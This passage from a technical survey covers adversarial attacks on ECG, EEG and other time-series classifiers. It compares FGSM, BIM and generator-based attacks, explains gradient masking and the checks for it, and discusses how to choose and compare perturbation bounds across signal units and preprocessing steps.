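| Dataset | What the network classifies | Drop with FGSM (%) | Drop with BIM (%) |
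|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | engine noise, with or without a fault | 57.9 | 70.2 |
| Beef | spectra of pure and adulterated meat | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | power use of kettles, microwaves and toasters | 38.4 | 57.0 |

These figures probably understate how strong the attacks can be, for two reasons. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues did not use the test labels, so their attacks, like Zhang and Wu's on EEG, could turn a wrong prediction into a right one. They also left BIM's step size and number of steps at the CleverHans defaults and did not check whether more steps would do more damage.

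They also varied epsilon on FordA. As epsilon grew, BIM brought accuracy almost to zero, but FGSM stopped working at the larger values, as a single step would if the loss curves within the bound. In their example from ItalyPowerDemand, the dataset with the shortest series, both attacks needed an epsilon of at least 0.3, as expected from the argument about input size.

The perturbed series also lowered the accuracy of a second network, a fully convolutional one without the residual connections, trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell by 38.2% with the FGSM series and 42.8% with the BIM series. BIM's lead was therefore 4.6 points, down from 13.7 on the first network, which suggests that much of the gain from the extra steps is specific to the network that supplied the gradients.

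The archive includes some heart recordings, and one of the paper's illustrations shows FGSM changing the predicted class of an ECG. In one set of results from *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026), PGD succeeded on 94.6% of an ECG dataset, but on only about half of an artificial single-channel dataset.

### Learning to imitate the repeated attack

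Ten-step BIM needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the classifier for every window. *GENADA* avoids this by training a second network, the generator $G$, to output a perturbation directly. The classifier's weights stay fixed while the generator learns perturbations $\varepsilon\tanh(G(x))$ that push the classifier towards the wrong class. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the perturbation never exceeds $\varepsilon$. When the trained generator is used, the sign function replaces tanh and moves every sample by the full $\varepsilon$. An iterative version, iGENADA, applies the generator repeatedly in smaller steps.

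The tests used three two-class UCR datasets: PowerCons (144 readings per series), GunPoint (150) and Strawberry (235). The targets were an LSTM, which reads the series one step at a time; ResCNN, a residual convolutional network; and PatchTST, a transformer. Epsilon was 0.3 to 0.4 on normalized data, and BIM took ten steps. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of test series whose predicted class changed.

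| Dataset | Target | FGSM | BIM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 0.361 | 0.113 | 0.185 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 0.382 | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.572 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 0.382 | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.773 | 0.907 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 0.064 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
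| Strawberry | LSTM | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.789 | 0.757 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 0.629 | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 0.227 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |

A one-step test can make a network look much more robust than it is, as the FGSM and BIM columns show. On GunPoint, FGSM changes only 6.4% of ResCNN's predictions, but BIM changes 98.9%.

The generator beat BIM in three of the nine cases when it ran once, and in two when it ran repeatedly. These are the best results from several generator architectures, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. *GENADA* includes a scatter plot of time against effectiveness in which the generators are fastest, but it doesn't report the times as numbers. The generators are faster only after training, which took up to 200 passes through the data, so their speed is useful to someone who has to perturb many windows for the same classifier.

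*GENADA* also trains generators to copy stored BIM perturbations, so they need no further access to the classifier's gradients. These generators keep tanh because the sign function cannot reproduce BIM's intermediate values. On Strawberry, which had the most training data, the best generator nearly matched BIM. The paper calls BIM's fooling rate a hard upper limit for such copies, but one architecture exceeded it on two Strawberry targets. This is possible because an imperfect copy may happen to fool the classifier more often than the original.

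### When the gradient misleads

In one row of that table, BIM did worse than FGSM. On PowerCons, BIM changed 11.3% of the LSTM's predictions, while FGSM changed 36.1% and iGENADA changed 67.4%. BIM evidently missed damaging perturbations that the other attacks found. A tester using only BIM would have judged this LSTM the most robust of the nine classifiers.

This problem is called gradient masking. The network is no harder to fool, but following its gradients doesn't lead to the perturbations that fool it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from one conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and attacks designed to get around it defeated six of them completely and one partly. Masking can also happen by accident in a classifier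 with no deliberate defence, and several parts of biosignal systems make it more likely.

EEGWaveNet, one of the seizure detectors that Mohammadi and Zarei audit, consists of five networks that each vote for a class, and the majority decides. If a small change to the EEG lowers one network's seizure probability from 0.80 to 0.79, no vote changes. The detector's output is therefore constant almost everywhere, and its gradient there is zero. Mohammadi and Zarei instead attack the mean of the five probabilities, which responds to small changes, but they score the attack by the detector's decision. The mean and the majority vote can disagree. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6, yet three of the five networks vote "no seizure". An attack on the mean may therefore needlessly keep changing the probabilities of networks that already vote for the wrong class.

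**Rounding.** A 10-bit converter with a range of ±100 µV rounds EEG to steps of about 0.2 µV. Changing a reading by 0.01 µV usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is again zero almost everywhere. The same happens inside networks that store numbers at low precision to save power, as *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) explains for language models. *AERIAL* (2026) addresses the robustness of low-precision EEG decoders. To avoid the zero derivative, Athalye and colleagues round as usual when computing the network's output, but compute the gradient as if rounding left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps.

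**Saturated outputs.** Every term in the cross-entropy gradient is multiplied by the probability of a wrong class. When a network is very confident, all those probabilities can be so small that the computer stores them as zero. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so with two classes this happens once the correct score exceeds the other by a little over 100. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so the attack does not change the window. Until that point, a sign-based attack can still work because it ignores the gradient's size.

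Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, ran into this problem with undefended networks that tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots. They attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles with 20 steps of PGD. In a residual network trained on clear-cut bubbles, all 1,000 images had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step. In a small convolutional network, this was true of all the filled bubbles and none of the empty ones, so the network would have looked robust only to attacks on filled bubbles. They fixed this by computing the loss from the difference between the scores before softmax converts them to probabilities. A seizure detector that is nearly certain about quiet background EEG could have the same problem, although ballot marks are unusually easy to classify.

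Some classifiers also add randomness, for instance by shifting the window by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may not work for the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws.

### Checks on a failed attack

Several checks compare attacks whose order of strength is known in advance. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collect them in a checklist, and Athalye and colleagues give a shorter list of warning signs. Each of the following results suggests that the attack failed because of its gradients:

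- One step fools the network more often than many steps.
- A larger epsilon does not help, or accuracy stays above zero when epsilon is unlimited. An attacker who may change a window at will could replace it with a recording from another class, so a working attack must eventually succeed every time.
- Doubling the number of steps still increases the success rate, which means that the attack had not finished.
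- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the bound.
- An attack that uses only the network's outputs, or perturbations computed on a similar network, do better than the white-box attack.

Carlini and colleagues recommend making these comparisons window by window, because an average can hide windows on which the gradient attack fails and a cruder one succeeds. They also point out that BIM and PGD are too alike to count as independent tests.

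Recent papers still use these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies PGD from 1 to 200 steps and adds a standard set of gradient-based and gradient-free attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the classifier's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points. As expected, SPSA was weaker than PGD on nearly every classifier. The exception was Laplace RFC, where the comparison revealed gradient masking.

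It is also possible to test the gradient directly. *DRIFT* (2025) picks a random direction $v$, computes the loss a small distance $\eta$ to either side of the input, and compares the measured slope with the slope that the gradient predicts:

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v,y)-L(x-\eta v,y)}{2\eta} \approx v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x,y).$$

A large mismatch means that the computed gradient is wrong, but a match doesn't guarantee that the gradient is useful. For a majority vote, both compared values are usually zero, so the check passes even though the gradient is useless. *DRIFT* therefore also reports the gradient's size. Where the loss curves sharply, a gradient can be accurate at the window and still point the wrong way a short distance away.

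Carlini and colleagues warn that a classifier can pass every item on their list and still be easy to fool, so failing an item is more informative than passing one. The LSTM on PowerCons fails two, because both a single step and a generator did better than BIM. The generators learned from the LSTM's gradients, so those gradients must carry some useful information, and BIM probably got stuck on individual series. Random starts would help show whether it did, and a loss based on the scores would show whether saturation was the cause.

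## Setting epsilon for signals of different amplitude

All of these attacks require choosing epsilon first. The leads of one ECG can differ severalfold in amplitude, and EEG is smaller still, so a change that hardly matters on one channel may overwhelm the signal on another. Researchers have handled this in several ways, often using the same symbol for all of them.

### A fixed limit in microvolts

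The simplest rule sets the largest change in physical units:

$$|\delta_{c,t}| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ in } \mu\text{V}.$$

An epsilon set in volts lets every sample of every channel change by up to the same voltage. People who build recorders or read tracings can interpret this limit directly. For example, at the standard ECG scale of 10 mm per millivolt, a 10 µV change moves the trace by 0.1 mm.

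Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that classifies single-lead recordings as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms or noise. They ran PGD with an epsilon of 10 and 20 steps of size 1, but gave no unit for epsilon or the step size. Their data came from PhysioNet's public collection *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*. The header of a recording in that collection contains the entry "1000/mV", which means that the file stores 1 mV as 1,000. A second header from PhysioNet has the same entry. One stored unit is therefore 1 µV, and if the network receives the stored numbers unchanged, an epsilon of 10 is 10 µV. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, also read this epsilon as 10 µV.

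The epsilon of 10 is almost certainly in microvolts, because the other possible units do not fit the results. On z-normalized recordings, it would allow changes of ten standard deviations, enough to turn almost any ECG into any other. In millivolts, it would allow changes ten times the height of a QRS complex. Yet when two clinicians compared 250 of the smoothed adversarial examples with their originals, they judged, on average, that 98.6% of the pairs belonged to the same class.

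Jia and Liao also set the limit in physical units, but they use 0.1 mV for the limb leads and V1 and 0.2 mV for the chest leads V2 to V6. A single limit would allow only smaller perturbations relative to the signal on leads with larger amplitudes.

### From epsilon to a signal-to-noise ratio

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses that difference in decibels. The power of a signal is the mean of its squared samples. For a channel with a mean of zero, this equals $\sigma_c^2$, the square of the channel's standard deviation. FGSM moves each sample by either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, so every squared change is $\varepsilon^2$ and the perturbation's power is $\varepsilon^2$ too. Therefore

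$$\text{SNR}_c = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\varepsilon^2} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\sigma_c}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a limit $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 mV, a lead with a standard deviation of 0.15 mV has a ratio $\sigma_c/\varepsilon$ of 7.5 and an SNR of 17.5 dB, so the signal has 56 times the power of the perturbation. A lead with a standard deviation of 0.4 mV has a ratio of 20 and an SNR of 26 dB, so the signal has 400 times the power. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises the SNR by 6 dB on both leads.

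The formula gives the lowest SNR possible within the limit, because a perturbation has the most power when it changes every sample by epsilon. If only a share $q$ of the samples changes by epsilon and the rest are unchanged, the SNR is higher by $10\log_{10}(1/q)$, which is 10 dB when one sample in ten changes. A random start, with changes spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, has a third of the maximum power, so its SNR is 4.8 dB higher. PGD can leave samples inside the bound, so its perturbations may have less power than those of FGSM at the same epsilon. In the three-step example of the previous section, two samples moved by 0.05 mV and two by 0.02 mV, which makes the SNR 2.4 dB higher than if all four had moved by 0.05 mV.

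An offset in the signal can distort the SNR. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) computes SNRs for measurements from reaction wheels, which spin to turn a satellite. Its formula squares the readings without first subtracting the mean. By this formula, an ECG lead with a standard deviation of 0.15 mV has an SNR about 9 dB higher if its baseline is at 0.4 mV instead of zero, although the heartbeat and the perturbation are the same. For biosignals it makes more sense to subtract each channel's mean first.

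### One number on normalized input

Many classifiers receive z-normalized channels,

$$z_{c,t} = \frac{x_{c,t}-\mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu_c$ is the mean of channel $c$. An attacker can then apply one epsilon, without a unit, to the whole table $z$. Every channel now has a standard deviation of 1, so the lowest SNR is $20\log_{10}(1/\varepsilon)$, or 20 dB for an epsilon of 0.1 and 26 dB for 0.05. The epsilons of 0.3 to 0.4 in *GENADA* give only 8 to 10.5 dB. At those values the signal has just 6 to 11 times the power of the perturbation, which helps to explain the high fooling rates.

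Zhang and Wu measured the SNRs of their EEG perturbations, which lets us check the formula. For an epsilon of 0.1 on P300 and ERN, the formula gives 20.0 dB, and they measured 20.3 to 20.5 dB. For 0.05 on motor imagery, it gives 26.0 dB, and they measured 25.5 to 25.6 dB. The small differences arise because the networks' inputs did not have a standard deviation of exactly 1. The SNRs for random noise imply typical standard deviations of 1.05 on P300, 1.03 on ERN and 0.94 on motor imagery. The computed perturbations had SNRs up to 0.13 dB higher than the noise, so by the formula for $q$, at most about 3% of the samples were unchanged.

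Zhang and Wu did not name the unit of the original P300 data, but we can infer it from the size of the scaled signal. They subtracted the mean, divided by 10 rather than by the standard deviation, and clipped the result to ±5. The result had a typical size of 1.05, so the original signal had a typical size of about 10.5 units. Scalp EEG of 10.5 µV is ordinary, whereas 10.5 mV is impossible, so the unit must be the microvolt. An epsilon of 0.1 on the scaled signal is therefore 1 µV on the original.

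Zhang and Wu's epsilons follow three different rules because they normalized the P300, ERN and motor imagery data differently, although the resulting SNRs are similar. For P300, they divided every channel by 10, so epsilon is a fixed physical limit. For ERN, they used z-normalization, so the limit scales with the standard deviation. For motor imagery, they used a running mean and standard deviation with a decay factor of 0.999, which averages over roughly the last eight seconds at 128 readings per second. The limit on the original signal therefore rises and falls with its recent amplitude. If someone clenches their jaw and the EEG briefly becomes ten times larger, the permitted change also grows.

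### A share of each channel's standard deviation

Mohammadi and Zarei write the scaling into the bound itself:

$$|\delta_{c,t}| \le \varepsilon\,\sigma_c.$$

Epsilon again has no unit, and a value of 0.05 means 5% of the channel's standard deviation. If the classifier z-normalizes each channel with a fixed mean and standard deviation, scaling epsilon this way is equivalent to using the same epsilon for every channel of the normalized input.

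To see why, let $\eta$ be a perturbation of the normalized table, with $|\eta_{c,t}| \le \varepsilon$. Undoing the normalization gives

$$\sigma_c\,(z_{c,t}+\eta_{c,t}) + \mu_c = x_{c,t} + \sigma_c\,\eta_{c,t},$$

so adding $\eta$ to the normalized window has the same effect as adding $\delta_{c,t} = \sigma_c\,\eta_{c,t}$ to the raw one. The condition $|\eta_{c,t}| \le \varepsilon$ becomes $|\delta_{c,t}| \le \varepsilon\,\sigma_c$, and each permitted perturbation of one table corresponds to exactly one of the other.

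FGSM also picks corresponding perturbations. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{c,t}} = \frac{1}{\sigma_c}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{c,t}}.$$

Dividing by a positive number does not change a sign, so the attack raises and lowers the same samples in the raw and normalized signals. It moves each normalized sample by $\varepsilon$, which corresponds to $\varepsilon\,\sigma_c$ on the raw signal. With an epsilon of 0.05, a lead with a standard deviation of 0.4 mV changes by 0.02 mV, and one with a standard deviation of 0.15 mV changes by 0.0075 mV, whether the attacker works on the raw or the normalized signal.

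PGD is also equivalent on raw and normalized input, provided that the step size also scales with the channel's standard deviation. If an attack on the raw signal instead uses steps of 0.002 mV for both leads, the small lead can reach its limit in four steps while the large one needs ten. On normalized input, both could reach their limits in the same number of steps, so the two attacks can end at different perturbations. The equivalence fails for attacks that step along the gradient itself, as is usual under an L2 limit. A step proportional to $\partial L/\partial z_{c,t}$ on normalized input becomes proportional to $\sigma_c^2\,\partial L/\partial x_{c,t}$ on the raw signal, which favours large channels far more than a step computed on the raw signal would. If the classifier recomputes the mean and standard deviation after the perturbation, the equivalence no longer holds exactly even for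 FGSM.

The rule is most useful for comparing classifiers that scale their inputs differently. Mohammadi and Zarei's EEGNet receives z-normalized EEG, while another of their detectors, EventNet, takes raw microvolts. A plain epsilon of 0.05 would allow EEGNet's input to change by about 5% of its standard deviation, but EventNet's by only 0.05 µV. For a channel with a standard deviation of 20 µV, that is 0.25%, so EventNet would have looked much more robust only because its input is in microvolts. The scaled bound allows the same channel to change by 1 µV.

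The limit also depends on the stretch of signal used to compute $\sigma_c$. Mohammadi and Zarei compute it separately for each window, so the limit adapts to quiet and active periods but is also affected by artefacts. For example, four seconds of EEG might contain 512 readings with a standard deviation of 10 µV. If the electrode slips and produces a single reading of 500 µV, the standard deviation rises to about 24 µV, and the attacker may change all the other readings in the channel by more than twice as much as before. A measure of spread that ignores outliers, such as the interquartile range, would avoid this. The limit can also fall to zero, as it does for a disconnected channel that reads zero throughout.

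Windows can also overlap. EEGNet classifies four-second windows that start one second apart, so most readings appear in four windows, each with its own $\sigma_c$ and therefore its own limit. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes a related problem in attacks on forecasting models, where perturbing overlapping windows independently gives the same reading several contradictory changes that cannot all be written into one recording. Computing the standard deviation over the whole recording gives each reading a single limit, but it allows the same change in a quiet stretch as in an active one. This matters especially for EMG, where the signal nearly disappears when the muscle relaxes.

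### Limits tied to single readings, the range or the variance

A limit can also follow the signal from one sample to the next:

$$|\delta_{c,t}| \le \varepsilon\,|x_{c,t}|.$$

With an epsilon of 0.05, an ECG reading of 1 mV at the top of a QRS complex may change by up to 50 µV, a reading of 0.1 mV in a P wave by up to 5 µV, and a reading of zero not at all. The flat stretches between the waves, where a jagged perturbation would be easiest to see, therefore stay flat. However, this rules out small changes that could easily occur in practice, such as baseline noise.

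This limit is zero wherever the signal crosses zero, and the position of zero is partly arbitrary. The first PhysioNet recording begins at −418 stored units, or −0.418 mV, so a 5% limit allows a change of 21 µV there. Filtering out slow drift can bring that reading close to zero and leave almost no permitted change, although a cardiologist would see the same heartbeat. A perturbation that uses this limit in full has an SNR of exactly $20\log_{10}(1/\varepsilon)$ on every channel, because each squared change is $\varepsilon^2$ times the squared reading. An epsilon of 0.1 gives 20 dB, as it does on z-normalized input, but the changes are concentrated in the peaks.

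Longuet and colleagues test a special case of this rule, in which every reading grows by the same percentage. Scaling by more than 2% strongly affected how their networks graded a fault's urgency, but had much less effect on whether they detected a fault. In their other tests, they add random noise in proportion to the signal's amplitude. A percentage of the amplitude is easy to confuse with a percentage of the standard deviation. The abstract of Mohammadi and Zarei's paper describes their perturbations as 5–10% of "signal amplitude", although the bound uses the standard deviation. The difference can be large for an ECG because its QRS complexes are tall but brief. If a lead spans 1.2 mV from its lowest to its highest point and has a standard deviation of 0.15 mV, 5% of the span is 60 µV, which gives an SNR of 8 dB, while 5% of the standard deviation is 7.5 µV, which gives 26 dB.

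Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, multiply epsilon by the variance instead:

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{var}(x) = \varepsilon\,\sigma^2.$$

They attack large pretrained forecasting models and introduce this rule to treat series of different scales consistently, but it does so only if the series already have similar variances. The variance of a signal in millivolts is in square millivolts, so epsilon needs a unit of its own for the limit to be in millivolts. Relative to the standard deviation, the limit is $\varepsilon^{*}/\sigma = \varepsilon\,\sigma$, so doubling a signal's amplitude quadruples the permitted change and doubles its size relative to the signal. The attack also depends on the unit in which the signal is stored. For a lead with a standard deviation of 0.4 mV and an epsilon of 0.1, the rule gives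 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.016 mV, or 16 µV. For the same lead stored in microvolts, it gives 0.1 × 160,000 = 16,000 µV, forty times the standard deviation. The problem disappears for series with a variance of 1, because their variance and standard deviation are equal.

The next table shows an epsilon of 0.1 under each rule for two ECG leads with a mean of zero. The small lead has a standard deviation of 0.15 mV and the large lead 0.4 mV. In the second row, both leads are divided by their pooled standard deviation, about 0.30 mV, which a classifier's designers might choose to preserve the leads' relative heights.

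| Rule with epsilon = 0.1 | Limit, small lead | Limit, large lead | Lowest SNR, small lead | Lowest SNR, large lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mV | 100 µV | 100 µV | 3.5 dB | 12.0 dB |
| 0.1 × pooled standard deviation | 30 µV | 30 µV | 13.9 dB | 22.4 dB |
| 0.1 × each lead's standard deviation | 15 µV | 40 µV | 20 dB | 20 dB |
| 0.1 × each reading | 0 µV at a reading of zero, 100 µV at 1 mV | same | 20 dB | 20 dB |
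| 0.1 × variance, data in mV | 2.25 µV | 16 µV | 36.5 dB | 28.0 dB |
| 0.1 × variance, data in µV | 2,250 µV | 16,000 µV | −23.5 dB | −32.0 dB |

### Published values in common units

The table below uses the same conversions to compare published epsilons. The ECG rows assume standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.4 mV, and the microvolt column assumes 20 µV for the EEG experiments other than P300. These assumptions are rough because amplitude varies so much between people and electrodes. Each SNR is the lowest possible under the epsilon limit, except in Zhang and Wu's rows, which give their measurements for random noise of size epsilon.

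| Signal | Source | Published epsilon | Limit in µV | Share of standard deviation | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG, one lead | Han and colleagues | 10 | 10 | 2.5–6.7% | 23.5–32 dB |
| ECG, limb leads and V1 | Jia and Liao | 0.1 mV | 100 | 67% at 0.15 mV | 3.5 dB |
| ECG, V2–V6 | Jia and Liao | 0.2 mV | 200 | 50% at 0.4 mV | 6 dB |
| EEG, P300 | Zhang and Wu | 0.1 | 1 | 9.5% | 20.4 dB |
| EEG, ERN | Zhang and Wu | 0.1 | 1.9 | 9.7% | 20.3 dB |
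| EEG, motor imagery | Zhang and Wu | 0.05 | 1.1 | 5.3% | 25.5 dB |
| EEG, seizures | Mohammadi and Zarei | 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.2, 1, 2 | 1%, 5%, 10% | 40, 26, 20 dB |
| EEG, several people | *SAFE* | 1%, 3%, 5% | 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 1%, 3%, 5% | 40, 30.5, 26 dB |

Han and colleagues' epsilon is about ten times larger than Zhang and Wu's in microvolts, although it looks a hundred times larger. Relative to the signal, it is probably smaller. Most of the experiments allow changes of 1% to 10% of the standard deviation. Jia and Liao allow far larger changes because they only require the result to look like something a heart could produce, even if the change is visible.

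EMG epsilons convert the same way, but the result depends heavily on muscle activity. If the standard deviation is 0.5 mV during a firm grip and 0.01 mV at rest, a fixed limit of 10 µV gives 34 dB during the grip and 0 dB at rest, where the perturbation has as much power as the signal.

### What could justify a value

Epsilon can be based on sensor noise, since a classifier ought to tolerate changes as large as the errors a recorder regularly adds. But an epsilon large enough to cover all the noise also allows perturbations with much more power than the noise. Suppose a 12-lead ECG of 60,000 samples contains independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 µV. The largest error will typically be a little over four standard deviations, or almost 9 µV. With an epsilon of 9 µV, FGSM moves every sample by 9 µV, so the perturbation has about 20 times the power of the noise. An epsilon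 of 2 µV would match the noise's power.

Some disturbances are much larger than any EEG epsilon in the table. Mohammadi and Zarei imitate poor electrode contact by adding slow noise with peaks of 50, 100 and 200 µV. They set these amplitudes in microvolts because the noise from a bad electrode doesn't depend on how strong the patient's EEG is, but they took the values from general knowledge of the field instead of measuring real artefacts. An attack well below 50 µV could still have a shape that electrode noise never has. At 200 µV, two of the four detectors went from detecting more than half of the seizures in one collection to about 6% and 3%.

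A second approach is to ask clinicians what they can see. Han and colleagues showed two specialists 100 pairs of original and attacked ECGs, using an epsilon of 10 µV. The specialists picked out the attacked tracing 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% of the time for a smoothed version, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. An epsilon of 10 µV therefore does not guarantee that a change is invisible, even though it is only a tenth of a millimetre on standard ECG paper. However, the specialists may have seen the tracings enlarged, and they could compare each one with its original, which a doctor on a ward could not do.

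The difference between 95% and 62% may be due to the size of the perturbations as well as their smoothness. Han and colleagues limit the perturbation to ±10 µV before smoothing it. Smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, so the perturbation stays within ±10 µV, but neighbouring changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The smoothed perturbations therefore probably had less power, although both attacks used the same epsilon. Matching the SNRs of the two attacks could separate the effects of shape and size.

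How visible a change may be also depends on who looks at the signal. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, Shao, Geng and colleagues (2022) point out that PGD produces fewer unnatural-looking stretches when epsilon is low. They consider such attacks realistic for smartwatches because clinicians do not check those recordings and most wearers would not notice a suspicious one. By that reasoning, epsilon can be larger for a smartwatch ECG than for a hospital ECG.

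Clinicians can also judge whether the diagnosis is still correct, which is separate from whether they notice a change. A limit of 0.1 mV is enough to flatten a small P wave. It also lets an attacker raise the ST segment, the stretch after the QRS complex, by the same amount, which can be a sign of a heart attack when it occurs in neighbouring leads. A limit of 10 µV leaves much less room for such changes, at least on a typical ECG.

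The classifier's own margin offers a way to avoid fixing epsilon in advance. For each correctly classified window, a tester can look for the smallest epsilon that changes the prediction. A linear classifier with score $s$ and weights $w_{c,t}$ on the raw signal allows an exact calculation. Under the scaled bound, the score can change by at most $\varepsilon\sum\sigma_c|w_{c,t}|$, so the prediction flips at

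$$\varepsilon_{\min} = \frac{|s|}{\sum_{c,t}\sigma_c\,|w_{c,t}|}.$$

In the example from the section on FGSM, with 5,632 samples, weights of ±0.001 and standard deviations of 1, a window with a score of 0.075 flips at an epsilon of 0.075/5.632, or about 0.013. For a neural network, the tester has to repeat PGD with different epsilons. The smallest successful epsilon is an upper limit on the true margin, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller one. Multiplying it by a channel's standard deviation converts it to microvolts. But a margin of 2 µV is worrying only if ordinary changes in the signal can also flip the classification, which the margin alone does not show.

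Most experimenters choose a few epsilons or sweep over a range. When Zhang and Wu increased epsilon, accuracy fell quickly and then levelled off at a low value. A curve like this is more informative than the accuracy at a single epsilon, since two classifiers may be equally accurate at a large epsilon but differ at small ones. Longuet and colleagues chose their range with the help of engineers who know the equipment. They tested noise and drift down to an SNR of 35 dB, where the perturbation's typical size is 1.8% of the signal's. Below 35 dB their classifier always failed, so the range was wide enough to find where it stopped being robust.

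Researchers should not use a sweep of epsilon values to pick the one at which an attack looks best. Jia and Liao varied the limit on changes to the chest leads from 0.02 to 0.60 mV and chose 0.2 mV, where the success rate passed 90% and the altered ECGs still closely resembled the originals by a numerical measure of similarity. Cardiologists also judged changes below this limit to be plausible, which is a better reason for choosing it than the success rate, which the experiment was meant to measure. Zhang and Wu's experiments have the opposite problem, because the motor imagery networks were the most sensitive to noise but faced the weakest attack, with about a quarter of the power used on the other two tasks. The results therefore do not show which of the three tasks is most vulnerable.

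### Comparing results at the same epsilon

Two papers can both report accuracy at an epsilon of 0.1 and have tested very different attacks, as the table of rules shows. To compare the results, a reader needs to know the unit of the input and how each classifier scales it. The SNR for each channel shows much of the difference, but an average over channels can hide it. In the example with a limit of 0.02 mV, the mean SNR of the two leads is 21.8 dB, although neither lead's SNR is close to that value.

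Two attacks with the same SNR can still differ in their effect. In Mohammadi and Zarei's audit, white noise at 20 dB barely affected seizure detection, while FGSM at 26 dB disabled some detectors. Longer windows with more channels give an attacker more samples to change, so by the earlier argument about input size, the combined effect of those changes can grow even when epsilon and the SNR stay the same. If one study adds the perturbation before a filter and another adds it afterwards, the same limit also leaves different changes in the signal that reaches the network.

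Attacks can also differ in the point from which they measure epsilon. Han and colleagues clip each PGD step to within epsilon of the original recording. Shao and colleagues' formula instead clips each step to within epsilon of the previous one. Under that formula, Han and colleagues' settings of 20 steps of 1 µV and an epsilon of 10 µV could move a sample by 20 µV, because no single step would be large enough to be clipped. The formula may just contain a notation error, and the code may clip correctly. A simple check is to subtract the original recording from the attacked one and report the largest difference in microvolts.

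## Applying the bound before or after preprocessing

Software combines, filters and rescales the signal between the electrodes and the network, and an attacker can apply the bound epsilon before or after any of these steps. The same epsilon allows different changes at each point. Zhang and Wu apply it to the network's input, after all preprocessing. In one audit, Mohammadi and Zarei add noise to the raw recording but compute FGSM perturbations on windows that the detector has already preprocessed.

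### From the electrode to the network

*FEMBA on the Edge* (2026), which fits an EEG network onto a microcontroller, uses a typical preprocessing pipeline. It keeps frequencies from 1 to 75 Hz, removes 60 Hz mains hum, resamples to 256 readings per second, cuts the recording into five-second windows and scales each channel by its interquartile range. Other pipelines also change the reference, clip large values or pad short windows with zeros.

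**Referencing.** An EEG channel is a difference between voltages. If the voltage at each electrode may change by up to ε, the difference between two electrodes may change by up to 2ε, because one can rise while the other falls. With a common-average reference, which subtracts the mean of all electrodes, a channel may change by up to 1.9ε if there are 19 electrodes.

**Filtering and resampling.** For P300, Zhang and Wu started with 2,048 readings per second, filtered them to 1–40 Hz and resampled to 256 readings per second. A signal confined to that band has only about 2 × 39 = 78 independent values per second in each channel. A perturbation added after the filter can change all 256 readings independently, so it can contain frequencies above 40 Hz that the filter would have removed. An attacker who acts before the filter can change 2,048 readings, but most of the possible changes never reach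 the network. Real filters weaken unwanted frequencies rather than remove them completely. If a filter weakens a frequency tenfold, the attacker needs ten times the amplitude to compensate, which usually exceeds the bound.

This affects a comparison from the previous section, in which white noise at 20 dB barely disturbed seizure detection but FGSM at 26 dB disabled some detectors. The noise is added to a recording sampled at 256 Hz, so its power is spread up to 128 Hz. EEGNet's filter passes 0.5–40 Hz, which contains about 31% of that power. If nearly all the EEG lies in that band, the filter raises the SNR for the noise to about 25 dB, whereas the FGSM perturbation reaches the network at full power. The noise still has more power than the perturbation, so the comparison holds for EEGNet, but the difference is about 1 dB instead of 6.

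Zhang and Wu clip the rescaled P300 signal to ±5 and then add a perturbation of up to 0.1. A sample can therefore reach 5.1, a value the network would never receive in normal use.

**Normalization.** Noise added before this step can shrink the whole EEG. If the EEG $s$ has standard deviation $\sigma_s$ and independent noise has standard deviation $\sigma_n$, z-normalization multiplies the EEG by

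$$g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_n^2/\sigma_s^2}}$$

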